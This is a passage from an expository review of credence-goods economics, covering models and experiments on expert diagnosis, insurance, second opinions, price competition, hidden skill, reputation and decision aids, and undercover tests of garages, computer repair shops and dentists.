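| Precision bought | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (free) | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
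| 70% | 17.9% | 16.4% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| 100% | 14.5% | 13.0% |

The median precision experts bought was 80%, and they bought the efficient full precision in just under 14% of all cases. The median matches the prediction for a selfish expert when the major service costs 80, but this is partly a coincidence. At prices of 100 and 120, a selfish expert should buy nothing, yet most experts bought something.

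Prices affected spending on diagnosis in a way the model does not predict. Experts spent an average of 3.8 points overall, and about half a point more when the major service was priced at 120 than when margins were equal. In the model, a price of 120 makes it more tempting to sell everyone the major service and makes a diagnosis less worthwhile. A price of 80 should encourage diagnosis most, but spending at that price was not significantly higher than with equal margins.

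The paper offers no explanation. One possibility is that experts were more generous when they were better off than the client. An expert who sold the major service for 120 earned 60 before diagnosis costs and left an uninsured client with 30. At a price of 100, the expert earned 40 and the client was left with 50, and at 80 the amounts were 20 and 70. In a separate test, experts gave another person's earnings an average weight of 0.39 relative to their own when they were ahead, and only 0.10 when they were behind. An expert who already meant to follow her signal may therefore have been more willing to pay for a good one at the highest price. The evidence for this is weak, because experts who were more generous when ahead did not spend statistically significantly more on diagnosis, although those who were more generous when behind did.

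The case for unequal margins therefore has only partial support. In the two groups with a fixed signal, pricing the major service at 80 instead of 100 made experts about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the signal. The experiment does not show that the lower price made them buy a better diagnosis.

### How insurance weakens the incentive

In half of the rounds, clients had insurance that covered the full price of the service. A selfish expert should not care who pays, but a considerate one might, and the model predicts that she will diagnose less. The major service always solves the client's problem and, with insurance, costs him nothing extra, so she can serve him well without finding out what is wrong. Her concern for the client then leads to overtreatment at the insurer's expense.

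Experts did follow their signals less often when clients had insurance (71.5% of cases, against 75.9% without it). They also bought less precision, and the share who bought none rose from 16.1% to 20.7%. It is less clear whether considerate experts caused the change. The model predicts that considerate experts follow their signals more often than selfish ones when clients are uninsured and less often when clients are insured, but the data did not show this pattern.

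Insurance still increased the gains from trade, because 98% of insured clients consulted an expert, compared with 87% to 89% of uninsured ones. The design made the higher rate almost inevitable, because insured clients paid a premium of 80 whether or not they consulted anyone, and even an unsuccessful treatment left them better off than staying away. The insurance did not reimburse experts for diagnosis, and Balafoutas and colleagues limit their conclusion about diagnostic effort to such arrangements.

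### When a less precise test is better

Liu and Ma show that more precision can do harm even when it costs nothing, whereas all the contracts above rest on the assumption that it is desirable if its cost is low enough. In their model, the client's potential loss can take any value within a range, and larger losses cost more to repair. The expert examines the client, then either quotes a price for the repair or refuses the job.

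In one of their examples, every loss between 1 and 3 is equally likely, and a repair costs half the square of the loss. Repairs are worthwhile for losses up to 2. An expert who knows the exact loss turns down jobs that would cost her more than the price, and clients account for this when deciding what to pay. In the more profitable of the two main outcomes, she charges about 1.31 and repairs only losses up to about 1.62.

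Suppose instead that her test shows only whether the loss is above or below 2. She can then charge 1.5, the average loss below that point, and clients accept. She can't turn away the expensive repairs because she doesn't know which ones they are, so she does every worthwhile repair. Her average profit per client rises from about 0.135 to 0.167. Clients gain nothing on average, since the price equals the average loss they avoid.

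This result holds only if clients know which test the expert uses. Liu and Ma argue that this is sometimes realistic, since a car owner can check whether the mechanic used a basic code reader or a more detailed scan tool. The owner still cannot see how carefully the mechanic interpreted the reading.

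## Price competition and second opinions when experts can be sincerely wrong

A client who cannot tie an expert's pay to the result can still ask another expert and see whether the two agree. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) models a market in which clients use second opinions to check for careless diagnosis. These checks give experts an incentive to make an effort, but price competition weakens that incentive.

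### Checking one diagnosis against another

In the model, a client has one of very many possible problems, and each needs a different service. A close example is an intermittent electrical fault in a car, which can have hundreds of causes. Every service costs the expert the same and sells for the same price, so she gains nothing by giving a diagnosis she does not believe. Her only temptation is to skip the diagnostic work, which the client cannot observe.

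In the model described in *Determinants of Human Cooperation* (Schneider, 2017), an expert who makes the effort always finds the cause, while a careless one always names a wrong cause. Two careless experts will practically never pick the same wrong cause out of hundreds, so two matching diagnoses must be right. A client who enters the market should therefore either accept the first diagnosis or keep visiting experts until two agree.

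Suppose a solved problem is worth V to the client, each visit costs him s, the service costs p and a share x of diagnoses are careful. Accepting the first diagnosis gains him xV − p − s on average. Waiting until two diagnoses match gains him V − p − 2s/x on average, because he needs an average of 2/x visits to collect two correct diagnoses.

A careless expert sells only to clients who buy without checking. A careful expert also sells to half of those who check, because each of them ends up with two matching diagnoses and buys from one of the two experts. Effort is therefore worth p/2 multiplied by the share of visits that come from checking clients. A higher markup gives the expert a reason to diagnose, because a careless diagnosis can lose her the sale. It gave the mechanic no such reason in the garage with equal markups.

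However, experts cannot all be careful, because then nobody would pay for a second visit, and without second visits nobody would be careful. The market can settle only where clients are indifferent between checking and not checking, and experts between effort and guessing. If V = 150, s = 20, the price is 60 and effort costs 10, with no charge for the diagnosis itself, then 80% of diagnoses are careful and one client in six checks. Clients who check see more experts and so make a third of all visits. Effort therefore earns an expert 30 × 1/3 = 10 per visit, which equals its cost.

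### How price cutting removes the reward

When V = 150 and s = 20, clients are indifferent between checking and not checking at two levels of care, 80% and 33%. Price competition rules out the 80% level.

Suppose 80% of diagnoses are careful and one expert lowers her price from 60 to 59. Clients will accept a cheaper offer at slightly worse odds, so they check hers less often, and she can be careful slightly less often. A client loses about 0.24 from the reduced care but saves 1 on the price, so he prefers her. Clients who find that her diagnosis matches that of a colleague who charges more also always buy from her. Other experts have the same reason to undercut, so the share of careful diagnoses cannot stay at 80%.

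At 33%, a client saves 1 from a price cut of 1 but loses about 1.11 from the fall in care that comes with it, so clients avoid the cheaper expert and the undercutting stops. The table compares a regulated price with the lowest and highest prices that competition can sustain in this example.

| | Regulated price of 60 | Competitive price of 30 | Competitive price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful diagnoses | 80% | 33% | 33% |
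| Clients who check | 17% | 25% | 100% |
| Average visits per client | 1.25 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Client's gain | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Experts' profit per client | 50 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 90 | 22.5 | 10 |

Clients gain more at the regulated price, even though they pay at least twice as much. Even at that price, the market yields less than the 120 it would if every client made one visit to a careful expert.

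The competitive market would still fail if visits were cheaper. If a visit cost 10 instead of 20, a suitable regulated price could keep 92% of diagnoses careful. With price competition, that share would have to fall to 14%, and clients would need 14 visits on average to get two matching diagnoses. No price would be both low enough for clients and high enough to pay for experts' effort, so trade would stop. An earlier version, *Second Opinions and Price Competition Inefficiency in the Market for Expert Advice* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 1998), also reports that in some cases the market realises no gains from trade, and that price control raises total welfare.

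The case for price control depends on nobody being able to prove whether the service worked. Otherwise, as *Experts vs. discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2009) points out, a warranty and suitable prices would solve the problem. A regulator also has to find a suitable price. In this example, effort would never pay at a price of 15, and clients would stay away at any price above 100.

Schneider tested the theory with 360 participants, in 45 groups of four experts and four clients. Each client's problem was a number between 0 and 1, and only a service based on the correct number solved it. A solution was worth 13 points and effort cost 1 point. Schneider fixed prices at 2 points for a diagnosis and 5 for the service in 22 groups, and let experts set them in the other 23. One expert in four was highly skilled in some groups, and three in four in others. Highly skilled experts found the correct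 number half the time even without effort.

Price competition harmed some markets, but much less than the theory predicted, and markets with free prices did not collapse as expected. Competition lowered the price of the service, the part of the payment that rewards a correct diagnosis. In groups with few skilled experts, effort fell, but clients bought more readily after one diagnosis and efficiency rose slightly, though not significantly. In groups with many skilled experts, competition led to significantly fewer solved problems and more wrong services.

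### Clients who take the diagnosis elsewhere

Dulleck and Kerschbamer study competition from discounters, who sell whatever the client asks for and give no advice. Clients can prove that a repair failed, so an expert can again give herself a reason to diagnose by offering a warranty and charging a higher margin on the cheap repair. Discounters can then undercut her price for that repair.

In the garage, a diagnosis costs 10 and six clients in ten need only a gasket. The extra margin on those six has to cover the diagnosis for all ten, so it must be at least 10/0.6, or about 16.7. If experts compete and cannot sell below cost, they end up offering free diagnosis, radiators at their cost of 60, and gaskets at 36.7.

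A discounter sells the same gasket for 20. A client who has just learned that he needs one can save 16.7 by buying it there, and will do so if his switching costs are lower. Dulleck and Kerschbamer include in these costs time, effort and any remorse about leaving the expert who gave the advice. If the clients who need gaskets leave, the expert cannot recover the cost of diagnosis.

Experts diagnose every client if the switching cost is above 16.7. If it is below about 11 and an unsolved problem costs the client 150 while it lasts, experts stop giving advice. Clients then buy radiators from discounters without a diagnosis, which wastes 14 per client compared with diagnosing first.

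At switching costs in between, experts can keep their clients by making their advice less reliable. At a switching cost of 12, they diagnose 81% of clients and, without looking, tell the rest they need a gasket. A client who hears "gasket" now has an 11% chance of needing a radiator, which makes the expert's warranty valuable enough for him to stay. About 8% of all clients get a gasket that will not stop the leak. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this cheating. The expert believes a gasket is the more likely remedy, but she presents her guess as the result of a diagnosis.

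The paper's remedy is a diagnosis fee that the expert waives if the client buys from her. A client who learns that he needs a gasket pays the fee only if he leaves, and a fee of 5 is enough to keep him when the switching cost is 12. A client who hears that he needs a radiator owes no fee either way, so the expert gains nothing by recommending radiators without diagnosing the problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest this may explain why car and computer repairers often use such fees.

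### What disagreement reveals

When there are only two possible faults, careless experts can easily agree. Suppose two mechanics examine the leaking car independently and each is right 80% of the time. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, one of them is wrong, but the client cannot tell which, so the chance that he needs a radiator is still 40%, as it was before he asked anyone.

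When a problem has hundreds of possible causes, disagreement between two experts shows only that at least one of them is wrong. If 80% of diagnoses are careful, each of two conflicting diagnoses has a 44% chance of being right, and there is an 11% chance that both are wrong. Schneider shows that a client in this position should never pick one of the two diagnoses while there are other experts left to ask.

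These calculations assume that the experts' errors are independent. Two mechanics who always say "gasket" without opening the bonnet will agree every time and be wrong four times in ten. Agreement is also weak evidence if both experts relied on the same misleading test, or if two AI models share the same errors. Knowing the first diagnosis can also influence the second. Advisory Board (2022) reports advice from a *JAMA Dermatology* study that doctors giving second opinions should not see the first one if the aim is an independent diagnosis.

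Disagreement also does not show whether the wrong diagnosis was an honest mistake or fraud. Two honest, careful mechanics whose tests are right nine times in ten will still disagree about 18% of the time, while two dishonest mechanics who both earn more from radiator work will agree that the car needs it.

Medical studies find frequent disagreement between diagnoses. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and Beckman, 2017) compared primary care providers' referral diagnoses with specialists' final diagnoses. The final diagnosis was distinctly different in 21% of cases and better defined or refined in another 66%, according to KevinMD's *A physician's opinion on second opinions* (2021). The first clinician had asked for help in these cases, so the figures are weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary consultations.

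MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* (2015) cites a review in which between 10% and 62% of second opinions led to major changes in diagnosis or recommended treatment. It also cites a study of nearly 6,800 second opinions from a commercial service, in which more than 40% led to changes. A change is not necessarily a correction, so researchers would have to establish which doctor was right before they could know how often second opinions help.

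### When better diagnosis leads to more lying

More accurate diagnosis does not necessarily help clients who can seek second opinions. Baumann and Rasch find that if experts sometimes fail to recognise minor problems, they may offset an improvement in diagnosis by fraudulently recommending the major treatment more often, while clients seek second opinions as often as before.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 clients need a gasket and 40 need a radiator. A poor test makes honest mechanics recommend a radiator to 10 of the 60, so 10 of the 50 radiator recommendations are wrong. Suppose also that clients will accept a radiator recommendation as long as no more than one in five is wrong. If a better test reduces the honest errors to 4, mechanics can lie to 6 other clients who need a gasket, and the share of wrong recommendations stays the same. Clients have no more reason to check than before,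 and they do not benefit from the better test.

The offset depends on dishonest experts adjusting their behaviour and on clients judging recommendations by their overall reliability. Baumann and Rasch also find that the effects are less clear-cut when experts can miss major problems.

Second opinions can encourage bias. In four experiments in Sah and Loewenstein's *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, advisers with conflicts of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was low quality and shrank when they knew it was good.

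### Clients' own research and a test in repair shops

Clients can also research the problem themselves before they see an expert. *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts* (Agarwal, Liu and Prasad, 2019) compared this with second opinions in experiments with 244 participants. Clients' own research led to greater efficiency and more effort from experts than second opinions did. It also improved efficiency compared with giving clients no access to information, and clients preferred it. Making research cheaper raised efficiency further.

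This may be because a client who has done his own research can judge the diagnosis he gets, whereas a second expert may be as careless as the first. It is less clear which real markets the result applies to, because two abstracts of the paper differ. The published one describes experts who both diagnose and treat. The other, listed under Prasad, Liu and Agarwal (2019), describes markets that separate the two tasks, as Bester and Dahm's scheme does. In either case, the benefit depends on informative research, and a client who reads something misleading could reject a correct diagnosis.

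For *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) sent seven undercover customers with computers to 103 repair shops in Berlin, Bonn, Cologne and Munich. The researchers had damaged two memory modules in each computer so that it would not start, a fault that an expert should be able to diagnose in under ten minutes. Some customers mentioned no earlier opinion. Others said that another shop had diagnosed either a hardware problem (correct) or a hardware problem beyond repair (incorrect). The results exclude two shops that turned out to deal only with software.

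| What the customer mentioned | Shops | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier opinion | 33 | 76% | €189 |
| Correct earlier opinion | 34 | 68% | €212 |
| Incorrect earlier opinion | 34 | 79% | €242 |

The differences in repair success were not statistically significant. Prices were about 20% higher on average when the customer mentioned either earlier opinion than when he mentioned none, and the increase after the incorrect opinion was significant. Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shops may have expected a customer on his second visit to accept any offer, and may also have assumed he knew little about computers, particularly if he repeated a wrong diagnosis.

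The researchers had not expected about a quarter of the shops to fail at such a simple repair. They attribute the failures mainly to lack of skill, since almost anyone in Germany can open a repair shop with little or no training. Knowing that a customer has been elsewhere does not help a technician who can't find the fault, although being told of "a problem with the hardware" might have narrowed the search. With so few shops in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only what happens when a customer mentions an earlier opinion. The customers left before hearing a diagnosis, so they could not compare two findings and choose between them, which is how second opinions help in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model.

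## When clients cannot tell skilled experts from unskilled ones

Pay can change how hard experts work, but it cannot quickly change their ability. A better contract might have persuaded the technicians in the German repair shops who could not fix a simple fault to look for longer, but they still would not have known what to look for.

Liu and colleagues study hidden ability on its own. Diagnosis is free in their basic model, so experts have no reason to skip it and differ only in how often they are right. Whether the market works well depends partly on what experts do when they earn the same from either recommendation.

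### Two mechanics with the same price list

Suppose half of all mechanics are skilled and always find the fault, while the other half are right 60% of the time. As before, the minor repair costs 20, the major repair costs 60, a solved problem is worth 150, and four clients in ten need the major repair. The mechanic has no competitors, so she can charge as much as clients are willing to pay. Clients can see which repair they got, but she owes nothing if it fails.

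If clients could see her skill, a skilled mechanic would charge equal markups, follow her diagnosis and earn 114 per client, the whole surplus. An unskilled mechanic who followed her diagnosis would solve 84% of problems and create a surplus of 86.8. She would do better by fitting a radiator in every car, which would create a surplus of 90. When she finds a worn gasket, she is wrong 31% of the time, too often for the finding to be worth acting on. As before, findings are worth following only if more than about 65% of them are correct.

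When clients cannot see skill, an unskilled mechanic can copy any price list that a skilled one posts, so both earn the same. Suppose both charge the same markup on either repair and follow their diagnoses. Clients will pay what the average mechanic is worth to them, 120.4 for a gasket and 160.4 for a radiator, and every mechanic earns 100.4 per client. The skilled mechanic earns 13.6 less than if clients knew her skill, and the unskilled one earns 10.4 more. Liu and colleagues call this a cross-subsidy. Clients break even on average, but those who meet a skilled mechanic gain 13.6 and the others lose 13.6.

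Since both types earn the same, a mechanic also has no financial reason to become more skilled.

### What an indifferent mechanic recommends

With equal markups, an unskilled mechanic is indifferent between the two repairs, but she does not reliably know which one the client needs. Liu and colleagues therefore compare two assumptions. The first is that an indifferent expert follows her diagnosis, perhaps because she may have to justify her decision to a court or an insurer. The second is that she does whatever is best for the client given how reliable her diagnosis is, as a doctor who takes the Hippocratic Oath seriously might.

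A skilled mechanic behaves the same way under both assumptions. An unskilled mechanic acts on her findings under the first assumption but fits a radiator in every car under the second. The table shows these two outcomes and a third that can occur under either assumption.

| What mechanics do | Price of a gasket | Price of a radiator | Total surplus per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled ones follow their diagnoses, unskilled ones always fit radiators | 122 | 162 | 102 |
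| All follow their diagnoses | 120.4 | 160.4 | 100.4 |
| All always fit radiators | 110 or less | 150 | 90 |

In the second outcome, unskilled mechanics rely on diagnoses they should ignore. If clients knew how unreliable the diagnoses were, a mechanic who followed them would earn 86.8 and would switch to selling only radiators. Because clients pay her as if she were average, she earns 100.4 and has no reason to switch.

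In the third outcome, skilled mechanics ignore diagnoses they should use. A skilled mechanic could serve her clients better by switching to equal markups, but clients may suspect that anyone who posts such prices is unskilled. If they do, they will pay too little to make the switch worthwhile. She therefore keeps selling radiators to everyone, including the six clients in ten who she knows need only a gasket. She sells these unnecessary radiators knowingly, whereas an unskilled mechanic fits them as a sensible precaution.

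This third outcome requires very suspicious clients. If indifferent mechanics follow their diagnoses, clients must think that a mechanic with equal markups has less than a 12% chance of being skilled, although half of all mechanics are skilled. If indifferent mechanics do what is best for the client, clients must be certain that a mechanic with equal markups is unskilled. Liu and colleagues note that clients who do not revise their beliefs when they see unusual prices may destabilise such outcomes.

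The best outcome also requires an unskilled mechanic to know that she is unskilled. If she overrates her skill, she will act on her findings however much she cares about her clients. Real experts may also fit neither assumption, like the sellers in the 2011 experiment who overtreated clients even though equal markups gave them no financial reason to.

This implies that regulators can do harm by requiring experts to follow their diagnoses. Such a rule would move the garage from the first outcome to the second. It helps only if even the less skilled experts are fairly reliable.

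### When better skills bring no gain

Suppose mechanics have settled on selling every customer a radiator. Raising the share of skilled mechanics from 50% to 90% changes nothing, because they don't use their skill. Raising the precision of unskilled mechanics from 60% to 64% also changes nothing. Any money spent on training would then be wasted.

If unskilled mechanics' precision rises to 70%, a mechanic who follows her diagnosis creates a surplus of 93.6, even if clients are sure she is unskilled. She can therefore earn more with equal markups than the 90 she gets from selling only radiators, so the bad outcome cannot last. Total surplus rises from 90 to 103.8. Adding skilled mechanics cannot guarantee this increase as long as any unskilled ones remain, because clients can still suspect that a mechanic with unusual prices is unskilled. Liu and colleagues conclude that higher minimum standards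 can achieve more than a larger share of excellent experts.

More skill can also help less than expected because skilled experts may make less effort. *Expert qualification in markets for expert services* (Schneider and Bizer, 2017) reports that they made significantly less effort in Schneider's laboratory test of price competition. A larger share of skilled experts raised efficiency when prices were fixed, but made almost no difference when experts competed on price.

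### Certification and penalties

Perfect certification would let clients see who is skilled. In the garage example, total surplus would then be 102, 12 more than when everyone gets a radiator and the same as in the best outcome without certification. Liu and colleagues find that certification can raise efficiency and never lowers it, ignoring the cost of certifying. Certification also rewards learning, since an unskilled mechanic who became skilled would earn 114 per client instead of 90.

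In practice, a certificate is an imperfect guide to an expert's skill. Liu and colleagues point out that highly qualified experts can differ substantially in their diagnoses, and that professional training may leave out a skill that later proves important. They cite criticism in Germany that doctors learn too little mathematics and statistics at university.

Another option is a penalty for failed repairs, if a court can establish that a repair did not work. In this model, even a small penalty rules out the outcomes in which everyone gets the same repair. Suppose all mechanics sell only radiators, at 150, and now owe 10 for every failed repair. A skilled mechanic can list radiators at 149 and gaskets at 111, with margins of 89 and 91. She always knows which repair will work, so by following her diagnosis she never pays the penalty and earns an average of 90.2 instead of 90.

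An unskilled mechanic with the same price list would fit a radiator every time, because the expected penalty on a gasket, about 3, outweighs the gasket's higher margin. Clients gain at least 1 from either type, so it no longer matters whether they suspect the mechanic is unskilled. Without the penalty, both types would sell everyone a gasket at these prices, and clients would stay away. But a small penalty does not guarantee the best outcome, because unskilled mechanics may still follow diagnoses they should ignore.

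A large penalty for failed repairs can let clients infer a mechanic's skill from her prices. If a failed repair costs the mechanic 200, a skilled one can charge 160 for a gasket and 135 for a radiator and earn the full 114. An unskilled mechanic who copied these prices would earn at most about 77, so she prefers to sell everyone a radiator at 150 and earn 90.

Selling only radiators is efficient if the mechanic's precision is 60%. At 70% she should follow her diagnosis, but the penalties for her mistakes would cost her an average of 24 per client, so she still sells only radiators. This loses 3.6 of surplus per client. If clients could already see who was skilled, mechanics would make the efficient choice without a penalty, and adding one could only do harm.

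### Skilled experts who refuse help

Liu and colleagues expect AI diagnostic tools to help, since such tools could make the weakest experts more precise. But experts have to be willing to use them, and a skilled expert may worry that accepting help makes her look unskilled.

In *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, Dai and Singh (2020) model a doctor who can rely on her own judgment or order a test, possibly an AI tool, that is always right but places some burden on the patient. She cares about her patients and about her reputation among the colleagues who refer patients to her. These colleagues can see whether she ordered the test but not how skilled she is.

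Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs the client 100, a test that would prevent it costs him 5, and he is as likely to be ill as healthy. Without the test, a skilled doctor is right 90% of the time and an unskilled one 70%. Both should order it, because it prevents an average loss of 10 with the skilled doctor and 30 with the unskilled one. After subtracting the price of the test, skipping it leaves the client worse off by 5 with the skilled doctor and 25 with the unskilled one. If doctors care about the client's losses but also value a reputation for skill at between 5 and 25, skilled doctors skip the test to show their skill, while unskilled ones order it because skipping it would harm the client too much. Clients then do better with the unskilled doctor, whose test costs them 5, than with the skilled one, whose errors cost them an average of 10.

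Dai and Singh show that this is the only way the two types can reveal themselves through their testing decisions. It works only when reputation matters neither too little nor too much, so remedies can backfire. Paying doctors a fee of 5 per test raises both limits by 5, to 10 and 30. If reputation is worth 8 to them, the fee persuades skilled doctors to test. If it is worth 28, the fee deters unskilled doctors from skipping the test, so skipping it becomes a credible sign of skill. Fear of lawsuits and greater concern for clients can have the same effect. The paper's direct evidence is anecdotal. One medical expert told Dai and Singh that some senior doctors skip tests required by protocol when junior doctors are watching.

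*Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested a similar idea. The first had 300 participants, in groups of three experts and three clients, and used the garage's costs and values. One expert in each group received diagnoses that were right 75% of the time, while the other two received diagnoses that were right 50% of the time. Clients could recognise individual experts from round to round but could not see their skill.

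After ten rounds, experts could pay 10 points per round to raise their precision to 90%, and their prices rose by the same amount. Experts in half the groups could buy an improvement in their own skill, while those in the other half could rent an algorithmic decision aid, which clients knew the expert might ignore. Clients saw what each expert had bought, and the game continued for another 15 rounds.

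The second experiment, with 312 participants, offered only the aid and raised its price to 12. Some groups again played 15 more rounds, while others played only one more, so that their experts had no future reputation to protect.

| Decision aid | Skilled experts who rented it | Unskilled experts who rented it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first round on offer | 56% | 84% |
| First experiment, average of 15 rounds | 45% | 73% |
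| Second experiment, first of 15 rounds | 52% | 90% |
| Second experiment, single round | 67% | 79% |

The difference in the single-round groups was not statistically significant. The aid added 15 percentage points to skilled experts' precision and 40 to that of unskilled experts, which alone could explain why fewer skilled experts rented it. But the skill improvement offered the same gains at the same price as the aid, and the two types bought it equally often, which supports the reputational explanation.

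The evidence on what experts were thinking is weaker. In the second experiment, the gap came almost entirely from skilled experts who believed that clients would take renting the aid as a sign of low skill. Most experts expected clients to see it as a good sign, and 51% of clients did, while 32% saw it as a bad one. Erlei and Meub compared small groups, and they asked about these beliefs only after the game, when some experts may have been justifying what they had already done.

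Unlike in Dai and Singh's model, avoiding the aid did not necessarily hurt clients in these experiments. With equal markups, a client's average gain from a skilled expert was 57 without the aid. With the aid, it was also 57 in the first experiment, and 55 at the higher price in the second. The average gain from an unskilled expert who followed her own diagnoses without the aid was 40, so clients lost most when unskilled experts declined it. Unskilled experts did so more often when they had no reputation to build, with 21% declining the aid in the single-round groups and 10% at the same point in the longer game.

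In the first experiment, even widespread use of the aid helped clients little. The share of clients with a major problem who got only the minor repair fell from 29% to 25%, and efficiency rose from 61% to 63%. Unskilled experts who rented the aid tended to switch to prices that made the minor repair more profitable, which gave them a reason to ignore the aid's better diagnosis.

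## Undercover tests of garages, computer repairers and dentists

In the laboratory, researchers decide how accurate each expert's diagnosis is, so they can see when she ignores it. They can't control this in a real garage, but they can plant a fault in a car and take it to a mechanic who is unaware of the test. They then know which repair the car needs.

An unnecessary repair could be fraud or an honest error. To tell these apart, researchers can vary the expert's incentive to cheat while keeping the fault the same. Suppose they choose at random which repair shops to tell that the client has insurance, and 35% of those shops sell an unneeded part, compared with 20% of the others. Because the choice was random, the two groups should be equally skilled on average, so lack of skill alone can't explain the extra 15 percentage points, which suggest cheating. The other 20% may be honest errors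 or the work of shops that cheat clients whether or not they have insurance.

A shop might look less carefully for the fault when an insurer is paying, so some of the extra 15 points could be due to carelessness rather than fraud.

### A loose cable and low coolant

Henry Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, tested garages with a used Subaru. He loosened the battery cable and drained some of the coolant before each visit, told the mechanics that the car sometimes failed to start, and asked for a thorough inspection. A blog post that relays press coverage of the experiment, *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), gives these results for 40 garages:

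- 27 found the loose cable.
- 11 mentioned the low coolant.
- 10 recommended costly repairs that were plainly unnecessary, such as a new battery or starter motor.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer later reported that more than half of the repairs garages carried out in Schneider's study were unnecessary. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, note that Schneider pooled data from two studies and found overcharging, averaging $32, in only three of 51 visits.

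Fraud is a poor explanation for why 29 of the 40 garages did not mention the low coolant. Low coolant can ruin an engine and topping it up is an easy, legitimate sale, so a mechanic who noticed it had good reason to say so, unless she hoped to sell a new engine later. The loose cable is more ambiguous, because a dishonest mechanic could keep quiet about it and sell a battery. But 13 garages missed the cable and only 10 recommended costly unnecessary repairs, so at least three missed it without recommending such repairs. Checklists are an obvious way to try to prevent such oversights. In *Checklists and Worker Behaviour*, Jackson and Schneider (2015) tested them at an auto-repair firm.

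CTV News reported similar results from a Canadian test that used a car with a loose cable. Six of 19 garages found and fixed the cable. Four could not find the problem but did no unnecessary work, which looks like honest failure. The other nine recommended or carried out repairs the car did not need. One charged $507 to replace a good battery and two good spark plugs.

Schneider also varied the mechanics' motive by having the researchers pose, in matched pairs of visits, either as one-off clients or as clients who might come back. The prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the service, although it should discourage cheating. Either lack of skill or fraud could explain this result. A mechanic who doesn't know how to find a loose cable won't find it just because the client might return, and a client who can't tell that his new battery was unnecessary has no reason to go elsewhere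 next time.

Rasch and Waibel report that the diagnosis fee depended on the kind of client, so the mechanics seem to have noticed which kind they had. They also report that garages with more free capacity were more likely to recommend a repair, which suggests that some were looking for work.

The economists Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite the study to show how common fraud is, while Balafoutas and colleagues cite it to show that diagnosis can fail.

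### Computer repairs for insured clients

Motive had a much clearer effect in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016), a study of Austrian computer repairs. Undercover clients took computers with the same faulty memory module to 61 shops, and half of the clients said they had insurance, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. Most of the difference came from unneeded parts and overcharged working time.

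Some shops may have replaced extra parts as a precaution because the insurer was paying, which is not necessarily dishonest. The inflated working time is better evidence of dishonesty, because billing for hours that nobody worked does not benefit the client.

A few shops recommended replacing the whole computer, about equally often whether or not the client had insurance. Incompetence is a plausible explanation, because a dishonest shop would have more reason to recommend a replacement when an insurer was paying. But a shop that sells computers also gains from this advice whoever pays.

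### A client who guesses wrong

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, chose a very simple fault so that they could study fraud rather than incompetence. They pushed the memory modules of identical laptops slightly out of their slots, which caused a black screen and a series of beeps. A technician who opened the laptop could see the problem at once and only had to push the modules back in.

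The clients contacted 119 German shops by email before dropping off the laptops. Some included a guess about the fault, based on a website's explanation of the beeps. Others asked the shop to contact them again before doing the repair if it would cost more than a set amount.

| What the client added | Shops that provided a service | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | €38.21 |
| Correct guess (memory modules) | 24 | €44.85 |
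| Price limit of €50 | 23 | €47.09 |
| Wrong guess (main board) | 22 | €84.50 |
| Price limit of €200 | 24 | €86.86 |

A correct guess did not lower the average price, while a wrong guess more than doubled it. However, a single bill of €450 greatly raised the average for wrong guesses. Without that bill, the average was €67.10, 76% more than when the client added nothing. The increase after a price limit of €200 was larger and did not depend on one bill.

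When the researchers later surveyed 30 repair shops, 28 said the real fault was easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 said a client's wrong guess would probably or certainly not make the job take longer. These answers weigh against the possibility that the shops were only following the client's mistaken diagnosis, for example by testing the main board first and charging for the time.

The price limits are stronger evidence that shops were not just following the client's mistaken diagnosis. Clients who mentioned a limit of €200 did not blame any part, yet the price rose at least as much. Similarly, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer found in *Repairing the Damage* that garages quoted higher prices over the phone to callers who said they expected to pay more. Shops apparently respond to what they think a client will accept.

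Charging one client more than another for the same work is opportunistic but not fraudulent, whereas knowingly billing for needless extras is fraud. Kerschbamer and colleagues found claims for unrelated repairs or services in 10 of 46 cases where the client had guessed the fault wrongly or given a high price limit, compared with 5 of 71 cases in the other groups. These extras also cost more, averaging €174 compared with €74. Some shops may have been deferring to a client who had blamed the main board, but the results as a whole look more like shops taking advantage of clients who seemed ill-informed or willing to spend.

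The evidence of cheating is weaker for clients who added nothing to their email. Of the shops these clients contacted, 42% charged more than the average diagnosis fee of about €36, and Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude from this that roughly 40% charged suspiciously high prices. Some of these shops may have had a higher diagnosis fee.

Of the 119 shops, 116 got the laptop working, but in the second-opinion experiment described earlier, about a quarter of German shops failed to repair a computer with damaged memory modules. The fault that researchers choose therefore strongly affects how competent a trade appears in such tests.

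### One patient and 180 dentists

Medical diagnosis leaves more room for honest disagreement. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent a man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had a patch of decay between two teeth, confined to the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a patch, and four dentists who worked with the researchers agreed that he needed no treatment. He took the same X-ray to every visit.

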